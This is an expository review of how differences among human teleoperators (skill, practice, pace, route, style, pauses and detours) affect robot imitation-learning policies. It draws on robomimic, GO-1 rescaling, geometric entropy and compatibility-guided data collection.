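The best-known data on operator skill come from robomimic, a set of tasks and demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021. Six people steered a simulated arm with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a web browser. The researchers divided them by experience into "better", "okay" and "worse" pairs, and each person recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In the Can task, the robot moves a drink can from a large bin to a smaller one. In Square, it picks up a square nut and places it on a rod, which takes more precision. The better pair averaged about 9 seconds on Square, and the worse pair about 18.

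Mandlekar and colleagues tested six learning methods on these groups, including plain behaviour cloning, which chooses each action from the current observation, and a version with a recurrent network, which also carries information forward from earlier steps. A run counted as a success if the robot finished within 25 seconds.

| Training demonstrations | Plain behaviour cloning | Policy with memory |
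|---|---|---|
| Can, 100 from the better pair | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| Can, 100 from the worse pair | 56.7% | 92.0% |
| Can, both pairs together | 76.0% | 100% |
| Square, 100 from the better pair | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Square, 100 from the worse pair | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Square, both pairs together | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Memory shrank the gap between the better and worse pairs of operators from 27 points to 7 on Can, but only from 37 points to 27 on Square. Adding the worse pair's 100 Square demonstrations to the better pair's lowered plain behaviour cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%.

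The apparent success on Can is partly due to the 100% ceiling on success rates. A policy that succeeds 92.0% of the time fails more than ten times as often as one that succeeds 99.3% of the time. When hiring operators, a team also needs to know how many demonstrations from one person would replace those of another, and it can't work that out from a difference in success rates.

### How many demonstrations it takes to match

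In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) revisited robomimic's better and worse pairs to study that question. They define a data multiple, k, as the number of demonstrations one group needs divided by the number another group needs for their policies to reach the same success rate.

To measure it, they trained policies with memory on sets of 12 to 100 Square demonstrations and 10 to 100 Can demonstrations, 984 policies in all. They converted each success rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations N:

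log-odds = c + β ln N

The slope β is the same for every group, and the height c differs. If N better demonstrations match kN worse ones, then

c_better + β ln N = c_worse + β ln(kN)

and therefore

ln k = (c_better − c_worse) / β

On a graph, ln k is the horizontal distance between two parallel lines.

With 100 demonstrations of Square, policies trained on the better pair succeeded in 55% of runs, and those trained on the worse pair succeeded in 35%. The log-odds are 0.20 and −0.62, a difference of 0.82. Dividing this difference by the slope of about 1.6 gives ln k of roughly 0.5, so k is roughly 1.7. The fit across all sizes gives k = 1.55, which means a team would need 40 × 1.55 = 62 worse demonstrations to match 40 better ones.

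The lines are only approximately parallel. On Square, the lines for sets with worse demonstrations were somewhat flatter. If the multiple followed that difference, it would grow by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations, with a margin of error from 5% to 68%. The 95% interval around 1.55 runs from 1.39 to 1.73. It covers the randomness of training on these recordings but not the differences between people, so a different pair of inexperienced people could give a very different multiple.

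Guo and colleagues trained policies on 40 demonstrations of the Square task from each operator alone, repeating the training three times per operator. They estimated how many demonstrations each person needs compared with the average "better" operator.

| Operator's label | Demonstrations needed | Policy's median time to success |
|---|---|---|
| Better, first operator | 1.09 | 7.6 s |
| Better, second operator | 0.92 | 11.2 s |
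| Okay, first operator | 1.20 | 16.8 s |
| Okay, second operator | 1.58 | 14.1 s |
| Worse, first operator | 2.53 | 18.5 s |
| Worse, second operator | 1.41 | 18.8 s |

One of the "worse" operators produced more useful demonstrations than one of the "okay" ones, and the two "worse" operators' demonstrations differed widely in usefulness. With three training runs per operator, the small differences mean little, but the first "worse" operator clearly stands out. The labels describe experience, which is only a rough guide to how useful a person's demonstrations are. Some training methods instead estimate each operator's skill from the data and weight the demonstrations accordingly. Mandlekar and colleagues also report that the operators sat between tens and several thousands of miles from the simulation server, so video delay may account for some of what looks like low skill.

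### Slow policies that run out of time

Robomimic's 25-second limit matters a great deal because 13 of the worse pair's 100 Square demonstrations took longer than that. A robot that copied those two people perfectly would have failed 13% of the time. Guo and colleagues let every run continue for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded, so they could apply any shorter limit to the same runs afterwards.

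| Time limit | Data multiple on Square | Data multiple on Can |
|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 s | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 s | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 s | 1.08 | 1.58 |

On Square, most of the difference between the pairs disappears when the robot has more time. After training on 100 demonstrations from the worse pair, the success rate rises from 35% within 25 seconds to 52% within 100 seconds. With the better pair, it rises only from 55% to 57%. The result was even clearer in a smaller experiment with diffusion policies, also trained on 100 demonstrations. With the same extra time, their success rate rose from 62% to 75% for the worse pair and from 75% to 76% for the better pair. Diffusion policies trained on the worse pair's demonstrations were almost as reliable, but slower.

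The policies' slowness closely matches that of the operators they learned from. In demonstrations with a single grasp, the worse pair of operators took 1.74 times as long as the better pair to get from grasping the nut to placing it. For the policies, the ratio was 1.95. Pauses explain little of the difference between the operator pairs. The worse pair's Square recordings are 1.93 times as long on average, and 1.81 times as long after the researchers cut the moments when the gripper was barely moving.

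In some of the late successes, the robot dropped the nut or had to grasp it again before recovering. Guo and colleagues attribute about half of the narrowing of the gap between the pairs to these recoveries, but the share ranges from 47% to 92% depending on how a lost grasp is defined. "Slow" therefore includes robots that move slowly and robots that need several tries.

On the Can task, by contrast, the multiple falls only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the gap comes from runs that fail even when given four times as long. It is unclear why the tasks differ, and two simulated tasks are too few to show which pattern is more typical. The policies also received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images, so they did not have to work out those positions visually.

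Slowness matters little for a robot that clears a kitchen overnight, but it costs money in a factory. Even with the 100-second limit, policies trained on the worse pair's 100 Square demonstrations achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time.

### The extra cost of mixing operators

Large datasets pool many operators, so their value depends on how the demonstrations work together. The simplest assumption is that each one keeps the value it has within its own group. At the 25-second limit on Square, a worse demonstration is then worth 1/1.55, or about 0.65, of a better one, and in a half-and-half set the average value is

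(1 + 0.65) / 2 ≈ 0.82

The two groups' separate values predict that a mixed set would need 40 / 0.82, or about 49, demonstrations to match 40 better ones. Guo and colleagues measured a multiple of 1.37 for the mixed set, which gives 40 × 1.37, or about 55. Mixing the groups takes 13% more demonstrations than predicted, with a 95% interval of 6% to 21%.

This loss stays at 13% to 14% for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, whereas the gap between the groups shrinks when the robot has more time. On the Can task the loss is 9%, and the interval barely excludes zero.

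Sampling long demonstrations more often was not the main cause of the extra penalty. Robomimic's standard method picks starting points evenly across all recorded steps, so long demonstrations come up more often, and the worse pair supplied 66% of the training sequences in a set that was meant to be half theirs. The researchers retrained 576 policies, half of them with every demonstration equally likely to come up. The extra penalty was 14% with equal chances and 15% with the standard method.

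With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, training on the mixed set gave 47% success, compared with 52% for training on the worse pair's demonstrations alone. A weighted average of the two groups' separate success rates could not be lower than the worse pair's 52%.

Pooling demonstrations from two good operators also reduced policy success. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one of the better operators alone had success log-odds 0.60 higher on average than policies trained on both. For a policy that succeeds 25% of the time, that increase would raise success to about 38%. The likely reason is that the operators' personal styles conflict, so the same observation is paired with different actions. The effect of pooling also depends on which operators are combined. At 100 demonstrations, pairing the first "worse" operator with either of the "better" ones required about 30% more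 demonstrations than predicted, while pairing the second "worse" operator with the second "better" one required about 15% fewer.

A less skilled operator's existing recordings are still useful. Eighty mixed demonstrations are equivalent to 80 / 1.37, or about 58, better ones. A team that already has 40 better demonstrations therefore gains the equivalent of 18 more by adding 40 worse ones. Success rose with every such addition that Guo and colleagues tested. Used alone, the 40 worse demonstrations would be equivalent to about 26 better ones.

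Replacing 40 of the better demonstrations takes 62 of the worse ones, and each takes 1.93 times as long to record, so recording them takes about three times as long in total. At the 25-second limit, hiring the less experienced pair to record new demonstrations would be cheaper only if their hourly pay were less than a third of the better pair's. For adding to an existing set, it would have to be less than about a quarter.

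### Operators improve quickly

A person's skill can change within a few weeks of practice, although all these comparisons treat it as fixed. In the button-pressing study by Sakr and colleagues, models trained on people's first round of demonstrations succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 85% for models trained on their sixth. Nearly all of the improvement appeared between the study's two days, with no significant difference between rounds on the same day, which agrees with other research on how sleep consolidates motor skills. Path lengths became more consistent after one round, while jerk and effort took two.

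Working operators keep improving for much longer. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports logs from six people who collected data continuously while watching a flat screen. They started at about 180 to 400 successful items per working hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks, an increase of 2 to 4.5 times. Part of the improvement comes from better coordination. Novices tend to move one part of the robot at a time, such as the base, then the waist, then the arm, while experienced operators overlap these movements.

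The increase is at least as large as the twofold difference in speed between robomimic's better and worse pairs on Square. If policies copy speed as closely as they did there, policies trained on one operator's recordings from the first and seventh weeks could differ as much as policies trained on two people with different labels. The logs aren't enough to confirm this, because they combine faster movement with fewer failures and include no policies trained separately on early and late recordings. A team couldn't look for the difference if a dataset listed only the operator's name, but could if the dataset also listed the date of each recording.

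## Individual speed, route and style

Two operators can be equally good at a task and still move differently. Robomimic's two "better" operators gave about equally useful demonstrations, but policies trained on one operator's demonstrations took about 50% longer to finish the Square task than policies trained on the other's. Consistent differences in pace, route or grip make up a person's style. A team can't remove these differences by hiring better operators, and they can make training less effective. Pooling the two operators' demonstrations produced worse policies than using one operator's alone.

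### Pace is a personal trait

People differ in how fast they move even when they have no reason to hurry. In *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, Berret, Castanier and colleagues (2018) asked 38 people to point a straight arm at large targets at whatever pace felt comfortable. Every block of 20 movements lasted 75 seconds, so nobody could finish early by rushing. Their mean speeds still ranged from 20 to 84 degrees per second.

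Longer movements took longer, and for each person the relationship was close to a straight line. For the group as a whole it was

T = 0.63 + 0.008 A

where T is the duration in seconds and A the distance in degrees, so a 50-degree movement took about 1.03 seconds. The researchers defined a person's vigour as the inverse of the slope of their line. Across 425 measurements, 72% of the variance in vigour lay between people, 11% between one person's sessions, and 17% between blocks within a session.

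Berret and colleagues explain pace as a trade-off. A movement of duration T has a total cost

C(T) = L(T) + G(T)

Here L is physical effort, which falls as the movement gets slower, and G is a penalty for the time it takes, which rises. People choose the duration with the lowest total, so someone with a steeper G moves faster. On this account, an operator may be slow because time matters less to them rather than because they are clumsy. It is unclear why people weigh time differently. Neither the arm's inertia nor impulsivity predicted vigour significantly. Proneness to boredom accounted for 11% of the differences in vigour between people (p = 0.038), which is weak evidence because the researchers tested three traits.

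Individual differences in speed tend to persist when working conditions change. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026) had 20 people turn their right wrists inside a motorised exoskeleton, with and without resistance. Resistance slowed people down, but those who were fast without it tended to be fast with it (correlations above 0.71), and differences between people made up 81.2% of the variance. If the same holds for devices used to control robots, a heavy leader arm would slow all the operators but roughly preserve their order from fastest to slowest.

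Verdel and colleagues then connected the participants in ten pairs, each by a virtual elastic band. The slower partner's vigour predicted the pair's pace. But without resistance, both partners moved faster than they had alone, with the slower partner speeding up more, and they pulled on each other very little. So people have a preferred pace but don't hold to it very strongly, which makes it, in the terms used here, more like a habit than an intent.

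### Movement signatures

Pace is only part of what makes a person's movement recognisable. In *Mapping the complexity of motor variability*, Manuello, Ciceri and colleagues (2025) looked for a "motor fingerprint" in three sets of walking data, from 42, 7 and 31 people. They described each step by the angular velocities of the hip, knee and ankle, averaged over each tenth of the step to remove the effect of its duration. For each pair of steps, they shifted and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. They then used these differences to plot the steps as points on a plane. Each person's steps covered a characteristic region, which stayed consistent across repeated walks and, in the largest set, across different sounds played to the walkers. The fingerprint therefore includes how a person's steps vary as well as their average step.

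Walking is a heavily practised movement, so arm tasks are a better guide to robot operators. In *High intra-task and low inter-task correlations of motor skills in humans* (Kasuga, Heming and colleagues, 2022), 25 people did five arm tasks twice, including reaching, hitting falling balls and tracking a moving target. A clustering program grouped the rounds using 76 measures from each, with no labels showing whose they were. For 16 of the 25 people, it placed their two rounds next to each other. A random match would be right about once in 49 tries. Some of the measures were scores, such as the number of balls hit, so the matches reflect skill as well as style.

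Individual style also seems to be tied to the task. Within a task, 16 to 53% of pairs of measures were significantly correlated, but across tasks only 2.7 to 4.4% were. A team that profiles an operator on cup stacking has therefore learned little about how the same person will fold towels.

### Separating speed from route

In a robot dataset, all these personal differences end up in the action chunks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* that training should keep differences in the routes operators take, which show the robot real alternatives, but remove differences in speed along the same route, which only make the data harder to learn. They tested the claim about speed on AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million demonstrations recorded on one type of two-armed robot.

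Differences in speed cause trouble because each chunk has a fixed number of steps. Suppose a chunk has 20 steps, and two operators move a hand along the same line, one at 1 cm per step and the other at 2 cm. From the same starting image, the policy has to fit one chunk that ends after 20 cm and another that ends after 40 cm.

Shi and colleagues rejected two simple remedies. Giving every movement the same speed would erase the careful alignment before a plug goes in and the pause while water pours. Stretching every demonstration to the same length would leave the differences within each one, and would distort those that are long for a good reason, such as an object that starts further away.

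Instead they trained a separate network, the action rate model, to predict how far the hand normally travels from a given observation. They measure the distance in a chunk, v, by scaling each dimension of the hand's movement to a common range and adding up the absolute displacements. The training objective is

loss(ARM) = average over all chunks of (ARM(o) − v(a₁ … a_T))²

where T is the normal chunk length. Squared error again gives an average, and here an average is what the researchers want. They also froze the part of the network that processes images, so that it could not memorise individual recordings.

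For each training example, they then look for the number of recorded steps, L, that covers the predicted distance:

L = the value between 0.5T and 1.5T that minimises |ARM(o) − v(a₁ … a_L)|

Finally, they interpolate those L steps into T new ones. If the two operators in the example supply equal numbers of chunks, the model predicts a distance of 30 cm. The slow operator covers that distance in the next 30 steps and the fast operator in the next 15. Interpolating both sequences to 20 steps produces identical chunks and leaves the hand's path unchanged.

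The new pace is a compromise that favours the slow operator. With one demonstration each, the slow operator takes twice as many steps along the line and supplies two-thirds of the chunks, so the prediction drops to about 27 cm. The limits on L also leave extreme differences partly in place. If the fast operator moved at 4 cm per step and each operator again supplied half of the chunks, the prediction would be 50 cm, but the slow operator's chunk would stop at the 30-step limit, after 30 cm.

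To test the method, the researchers trained GO-1, a vision-language-action model, on a tenth of AgiBot World and then on demonstrations of four tasks. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for completed stages.

| Task | Original speeds | Rescaled in both stages of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Folding shorts | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Making a sandwich | 0.67 | 0.73 |
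| Wiping a table | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Rescaling only the large first dataset raised the average to 0.49, and rescaling only the task demonstrations raised it to 0.50. GO-1 also reached 0.53 with 2.5 times as much unscaled data in the first stage.

Rescaling helped more when people had recorded few demonstrations of a task. A model already trained on the full dataset did better at both wiping the table and making the sandwich after further training on 60 rescaled demonstrations than on 120 raw ones. With 15 demonstrations, rescaling raised the sandwich score from 0.35 to 0.52 and the wiping score from 0.38 to 0.53. On these two tasks, a team could halve its recording time by rescaling its data.

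These are good results for a change that adds no data, and they show that GO-1 learned better from more uniform speeds. The comparison didn't test whether varied routes help, because every version kept the routes as recorded.

### When speed carries information

Shi and colleagues call variation in speed undesirable noise, and for much ordinary handling that seems right. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (2026) supports this view, reporting that operators moved 0.88 to 1.33 times as fast far from the object as they did near it. If the difficulty of the task had made them slow, they should have been much slower near the object.

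In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict speed from the hand's path, the wrist camera's images and the instruction. On DROID, a large public set of teleoperated demonstrations, they subtracted each recording's average speed (on a logarithmic scale). The network predicted 94% of the remaining variation in recordings it had not trained on. So operators slow down at predictable points, such as just before a grasp, and a method that evened out these changes would remove a real pattern.

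But part of that pattern comes from the equipment. Moon and colleagues also had recordings of people who held a gripper in their hand instead of steering a robot. When the network retimed the DROID movements to match these people's pace, the arm moved 1.57 times as fast near grasps and releases but only 1.28 times as fast between them. People holding a gripper slow down less around a grasp, so some of the operators' caution there was a response to the equipment.

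Retiming recordings works better than selecting the fast ones. A policy trained on DROID's fastest 16,609 recordings, which were 1.5 times as fast as the average, ran only 1.07 times as fast as a policy trained on all 74,546. On a real robot that stacked three cups, training on the fastest quarter of the recordings gave 9 successes in 30 attempts. Training on all of them, retimed to the pace of that quarter, gave 29 in 30 and cut the time from 6.02 seconds to 3.50 at the fastest setting that did not reduce successes. The fastest quarter was also a much smaller training set, so its failures may have had little to do with speed.

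In some tasks, a person's timing is the skill. Shi and colleagues say that their method can't be applied to ping-pong, where the speed of the bat determines where the ball goes. Speed can also matter in ordinary tasks, though less obviously. A robot that follows the same path 1.5 times as fast, the most that the action rate model allows, needs 2.25 times the acceleration, which could be enough to spill a full cup. *Refinement of Accelerated Demonstrations via Incremental Iterative Reference Learning Control* (2026) warns that a sped-up recording may no longer be executable once the contact forces change, and that a controller stiff enough to follow it anyway can make the robot press so hard that it triggers its protective stop.

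The robot also limits speed. According to *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, recent methods reach two to three times the demonstration speed before success collapses, at about the point where many retimed steps require more movement than the controller can produce in one period. The action rate model stays below that speed range.

A policy that performs as well as the expert at the usual speed may do worse at another, and a test at a single speed would miss this. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) therefore proposes running the expert and the trained policy from the same starting conditions at many speeds.

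### How much variety in route is useful

Research on route variety reached a less favorable conclusion than Shi and colleagues did. *Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that route variety helps up to a point and then does harm, and that a pretrained model did not benefit from it.

Their measure applies to the stretches in which the hand travels freely, before a grasp or a release. It strips out everything except the shape of the path:

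1. Place 50 points at equal distances along the path, which removes speed.
2. Shift the path so that it ends at the origin, and rotate it to match the orientation of the target.
3. Divide by the distance from start to end, so that long and short reaches become comparable.

Each path is now a list of 150 numbers. The researchers compute the covariance matrix of these lists across the dataset and take its eigenvalues λ, which give the variance along each independent way in which the paths differ. With p as each eigenvalue's share of the total, the number of ways that matter is

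d = exp(−Σ p ln p)

and the geometric entropy is

H = ln d + ln Σ λ

If all the variance lies along one direction, d is 1. Splitting the same variance equally between two directions raises d to 2 and increases H by ln 2, or 0.69. Doubling the size of every deviation quadruples the variance and increases H by ln 4, or 1.39. A detour that all operators make in the same way adds nothing to H, because the covariance measures only deviations from the average path.

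Luo and colleagues used a script to vary the demonstrations in simulation. A motion planner sent the hand through an extra point on a circle above the target, either in a random direction each time or always in the same direction. For stacking a cube, direct approaches had an entropy of 2.90. Approaches through a circle of 10 cm radius had an entropy of 3.67 when the direction was random and 3.00 when it was constant.

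Diffusion policies trained from scratch did best at a middle level of entropy, and that level was lower when there were more demonstrations. For π₀.₅, a pretrained vision-language-action model, success at stacking fell steadily as entropy rose. The researchers attribute these differences to how well the policy already handles the task. Covering more of the space around the target helps a weak policy, but a strong one has little left to gain and is still hindered by contradictory examples.

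For the tests on a real arm, three people recorded 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of diversity for three tasks. Success at stacking cubes peaked at an entropy of about 3.3, while success at putting a toy in a basket and at opening a drawer only declined as entropy increased. Because the diversity levels were part of the design, neither experiment measures how much operators vary their demonstrations when left to themselves.

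Policies don't always respond to scripted and human variety in the same way. Wang (2026), in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, built a policy that retrieves chunks of stored demonstrations from similar moments and then corrects them. On 40 human demonstrations of handing over a cube, correcting a weighted average of many chunks succeeded 22.4 percentage points more often than correcting the single closest chunk. On scripted or densely recorded data, the advantage shrank or slightly reversed. People also tend to approach from the same side every time, unlike a planner that picks a new random direction each time.

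The entropy measure also can't distinguish paths that split into two groups from paths that spread evenly, because it depends only on the covariance. Suppose half the paths pass a post 10 cm to its left and half pass 10 cm to its right. Their variance is 100 square centimetres, the same as for paths spread evenly from 17.3 cm on one side to 17.3 cm on the other. The two datasets could have the same entropy but pose quite different problems for a policy that averages incompatible strategies.

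### Reconciling the two findings

Shi and colleagues changed speeds but not routes, while Luo and colleagues changed routes and used a measure that ignores speed, so their measurements don't conflict. The disagreement is over Shi and colleagues' untested assumption that variety in route is worth keeping. That assumption looks doubtful for their own model, GO-1, because it is pretrained like π₀.₅.

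A plausible explanation of both results is that varied routes both help and hinder learning, whereas varied speed usually only hinders it. When an operator takes an unusual route, the hand visits new places, and the recording shows how to continue from each of them, which helps a robot that later drifts there. But wherever the route overlaps with others, the recording also adds a conflicting action. As the data grow, the benefit shrinks because the recordings already cover most of the places the robot will reach, but the contradictions remain. That would explain the rise and fall that Luo and colleagues found. An operator who follows the usual route slowly takes the hand nowhere new and still contradicts the faster operators.

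The explanation also applies to ping-pong. When an object is in flight or a liquid is moving, its velocity is part of the situation, so a different speed does lead to a new situation.

To settle the question, researchers would need to have ordinary operators record a task in their own way, then train policies on four versions of the data: as recorded, with uniform speeds, with uniform routes, and with both made uniform. If the explanation is right, uniform speeds should help at every dataset size, while uniform routes should hurt a policy trained from scratch on a few demonstrations but help a pretrained one. The prediction that uniform routes help a pretrained policy is the least certain, because π₀.₅'s steady decline comes from a single simulated task.

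### Asking operators to match each other

A team can also address differences in style while collecting demonstrations. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes some operators who reach across the table and then down to a nut, and others who reach down and then across. Both ways work, and people choose between them without thinking. In the paper's simulated Round Nut task, a policy trained on 30 demonstrations from one proficient operator succeeded 13.3% of the time. Adding ten more from the same person raised the success rate to 26.7%, while instead adding ten from the least compatible of the other operators lowered it to 7.3%.

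Their measure of compatibility compares a new action a with the prediction of the existing policy π in the same state s:

M = 1 − min((π(s) − a)² / λ, 1) if the state is familiar

M = 1 if it is not

The researchers judge whether a situation is familiar by training five policies and checking whether their predictions agree. With λ at 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 between the operator's action and the policy's prediction gives a score of 0.75, and a squared difference of 0.4 or more gives zero. An unusual action lowers the score only in situations the policy already knows, so the score roughly separates demonstrations that contradict old data from those that cover new situations.

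Deleting the incompatible steps afterwards limited the damage. In the Square task, the least compatible operator's demonstrations lowered the success rate from 38.7% to 27.3%. Filtering raised it to 37.3%, so that operator's data still brought no improvement.

Guiding people during recording had a larger effect. Operators first watched five performances in the established style. While they recorded, a light showed green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the steps scored zero, the program rejected the demonstration and showed the three worst stretches next to similar moments from the original set.

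In one experiment, a real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original operator always tilted the pan forwards, and the policy trained on those demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Four new people then each added five demonstrations without guidance. Some tilted the pan sideways, the resulting policies mixed the two movements, and average success fell to 30%. When the same four people gave demonstrations with guidance, average success rose to 85%, but they always did the guided round last, so some of the gain may be practice. A simulated study avoided that problem by randomly assigning 16 people to work with or without guidance. It found a smaller difference, with 15.7% success with guidance and 9.6% without.

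The people with the pan needed only one or two rounds of feedback to change how they tilted it. This is good evidence that their regular sideways tilt was a habit, and better evidence than any recording of it could provide.

Gandhi and colleagues point out the method's largest assumption, that the first operator's style is the right one. In their example, if the first operator adds cereal before milk in the original demonstrations, the program will steer every later operator towards doing the same, including those who care about the order.

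### When style is what the user wants

Some differences in style matter to users, who may want a robot to press harder when it wipes a table or to fold a shirt more loosely. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that keeps such differences and lets the user choose among them.

During training, an encoder network turns each demonstration into a single number z, and the policy receives z along with the observation. The same image can now lead to a light wipe or a firm one without contradiction. The training objective adds a term to ordinary behaviour cloning:

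loss = cloning loss + λ × average over pairs of (|z_i − z_j| − β d_ij)²

Here d_ij is how much demonstrations i and j differ in their movements and sensor readings, and β is a scale that the model learns. The extra term spaces the demonstrations evenly, so that a value of z halfway between two others gives behaviour about halfway between them. At run time, a language model converts a request such as "a bit more firmly" into a value of z, given only what the two ends of the range mean.

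The researchers trained the policy on 30 simulated wipes at five heights, where a lower hand presses harder, and on 15 real folds at three degrees of tightness. The policy came closer to the requested style than policies that took the words directly as input, except when those policies had labels for every style in the data.

The test conditions were favourable. Another language model wrote the requests, so no real user took part, and the demonstrations in each task differed in one way that the researchers had chosen. Ordinary operators differ in pace, route and pressure at once, and a single number would blend all three. A user who asked for a firmer wipe might then also get a faster one.

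TacStyle still points to a risk in removing differences in style before training. A team that trained all its operators to wipe with the same pressure would get a more consistent policy, but would have no examples of the lighter touch a customer might want. Whether a difference is noise or a useful option depends on the people who will live with the robot, who may not include the operators.

### Tracing a behaviour to one person

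If a robot has picked up an unwelcome habit, the obvious remedy is to find out who taught it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested whether records of training make that possible. Their simulated robot carries an object through one of two gaps in a wall, and several users take turns to correct it. The users are programs with fixed preferences about the gap, the drop position and the speed. This allowed the researchers to rerun the whole history without one of them and measure that user's true influence:

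influence of user v = behaviour of the trained robot − behaviour of the robot that never met v

A real team can't do this and has to estimate the influence from its logs. Pathak and Krishna's main method leaves out one user's corrections and repeats the rest of the training in its original order. With six users, they compared the estimated ranking with the true one by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.25 when users took full control and 0.32 when they only moved the robot's action part of the way towards their choice. Counting each user's relevant corrections, which requires no retraining, gave 0.24 and 0.25.

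The correlation was 0.56 for the choice of gap but only about 0.1 for average speed. Speed is a very stable part of a person's style, yet it was the hardest part to trace in the robot. Perhaps one user can change which of two routes the robot chooses, whereas its speed blends small contributions from everyone.

The logs worked better for identifying a single user with a harmful preference. When one of three users preferred to drop the object just outside the target area, the method identified that user in 85 to 95% of runs.

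Removing the harmful user did not always remove the habit. In a further test, the other users all preferred the opposite gap and kept correcting the robot for eight rounds after the harmful user had left. The robot still chose the harmful user's gap 10 percentage points more often than it would have if it had never met that user, down from 66 points. The old corrections were still among the stored examples that each new round of training drew on. When the researchers deleted them, the difference fell to 1 point.

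The weak rankings may make the logs look worse than they are, because Pathak and Krishna calculated each user's true influence from one rerun. In this task, two runs of the same training can differ almost as much as runs with and without a user. On the other hand, their programmed users, unlike real people, never changed their minds, so the logs might do worse in practice.

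## Pauses, detours and repeated corrections

An operator's personal pace or route is regular, so a policy can copy it easily. Recordings also contain movements that aren't personal style, such as stopping to check the video, swinging around a position the arm can't reach, or trying a third time to line up a peg. Operators often make these movements because of the equipment, and teams usually keep the recordings because the task succeeded. The robot copies some of the movements almost in full and smooths others out, and a short pause in the recordings can lead it to stop and never start moving again.

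### How much of a detour the robot keeps

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* measured the effect of pauses and detours on a two-armed robot whose right arm moves a block and whose left arm then does the same. The study fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π₀.₅ four times, each time on 100 demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 contained pauses and detours. Those demonstrations had 33% longer wrist paths than the clean ones, about 1.8 times the jerk, and an average of 1.6 pauses longer than 0.3 seconds instead of 1.1.

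| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of the policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Joint jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk of the policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Policy's time to finish (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

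The share that survives training is the increase in the policy divided by the increase in the demonstrations. Between the first and last columns, using the team's unrounded figures for the path, that gives

path: 0.194 / 0.215 ≈ 0.90

jerk: (4.21 − 3.23) / (5.46 − 3.29) = 0.98 / 2.17 ≈ 0.45

The path figure is fairly steady, at 86% when half the demonstrations contain detours. The jerk figure varies from 9% when a fifth of the demonstrations contain detours to 52% when half do, so "about 45%" describes only one comparison. The experiment also covers only one task and one model. Even the policy trained on clean demonstrations moved the wrist 0.11 m further than the operators had, about half the distance that the detours added to the demonstrations.

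The robots' pauses increased unevenly as the share of detours in their training data rose, with 24.0, 23.3, 37.0 and 32.0 brief slowdowns per ten runs. Stop-and-start movement increased more clearly, from 10.8 to 19.1 speed peaks per metre. The robot trained on the most detours took 29% longer to finish because it travelled further and waited more, although its average speed while moving hardly changed.

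### Why jitter fades and a detour stays

Averaging is the most likely explanation. If 80 of 100 demonstrations swing 5 cm to the right at the same place and the other 20 go straight, the average path there is 4 cm to the right, so most of the detour remains. If a twitch also shifts each demonstration by 5 mm there in a random direction, the average of the 100 shifts is typically about 5/√100, or 0.5 mm.

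This explanation is still a conjecture for π₀.₅, because a flow-matching policy could in principle reproduce individual twitches instead of averaging them. In practice, such policies often behave much as if they were averaging. Lazzati and colleagues, for example, found no significant evidence that the diffusion policies they trained had learned several distinct actions for the same situation. A direct test would put the detours in a different place in each demonstration. If the explanation is right, the policy should then reproduce much less of the extra path.

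The Maniformer team suspects that pauses and corrections pair the same situation with more varied actions, so that successive action chunks disagree. They measured how much the robot's velocity jumps between chunks, as a fraction of its velocity before the jump. This fraction rose from 0.36 with clean data to 0.58 with 20% detours, when overall jerk had barely changed, and to 0.78 with 80% detours. If the team is right, the policy itself generates some of its jerk where chunks meet, and it copies less than 45% of the operators' added jerk.

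### A policy cannot see how long it has waited

Pauses are harder to learn than detours because nothing in the scene changes during them. Suppose an operator holds a plug still above a socket for one second and then lowers it, recorded at ten frames per second. The recording of the pause contains ten nearly identical images, nine paired with "stay" and one with "go down". The operator may have lowered the plug because it had stopped swinging or because a second felt long enough. Two consecutive frames show that the arm is still, but not how long it has been still. The demonstration is non-Markovian, meaning that the right action depends on more than the current observation.

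The policy learned from these ten pairs depends on the training objective. Squared error favours the average, which is a tenth of the downward movement, so the plug starts to creep down at once. Absolute error favours the median, which is no movement, so the robot waits forever. A policy that matches the probabilities has a one in ten chance of moving down at each step. Its average wait is right, but it moves down immediately a tenth of the time and is still waiting after 30 steps about 4% of the time.

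An action chunk avoids the problem if it covers the whole pause. A policy that plans just before the pause and executes the next ten or more actions without taking a new observation will wait for one second and then move down.

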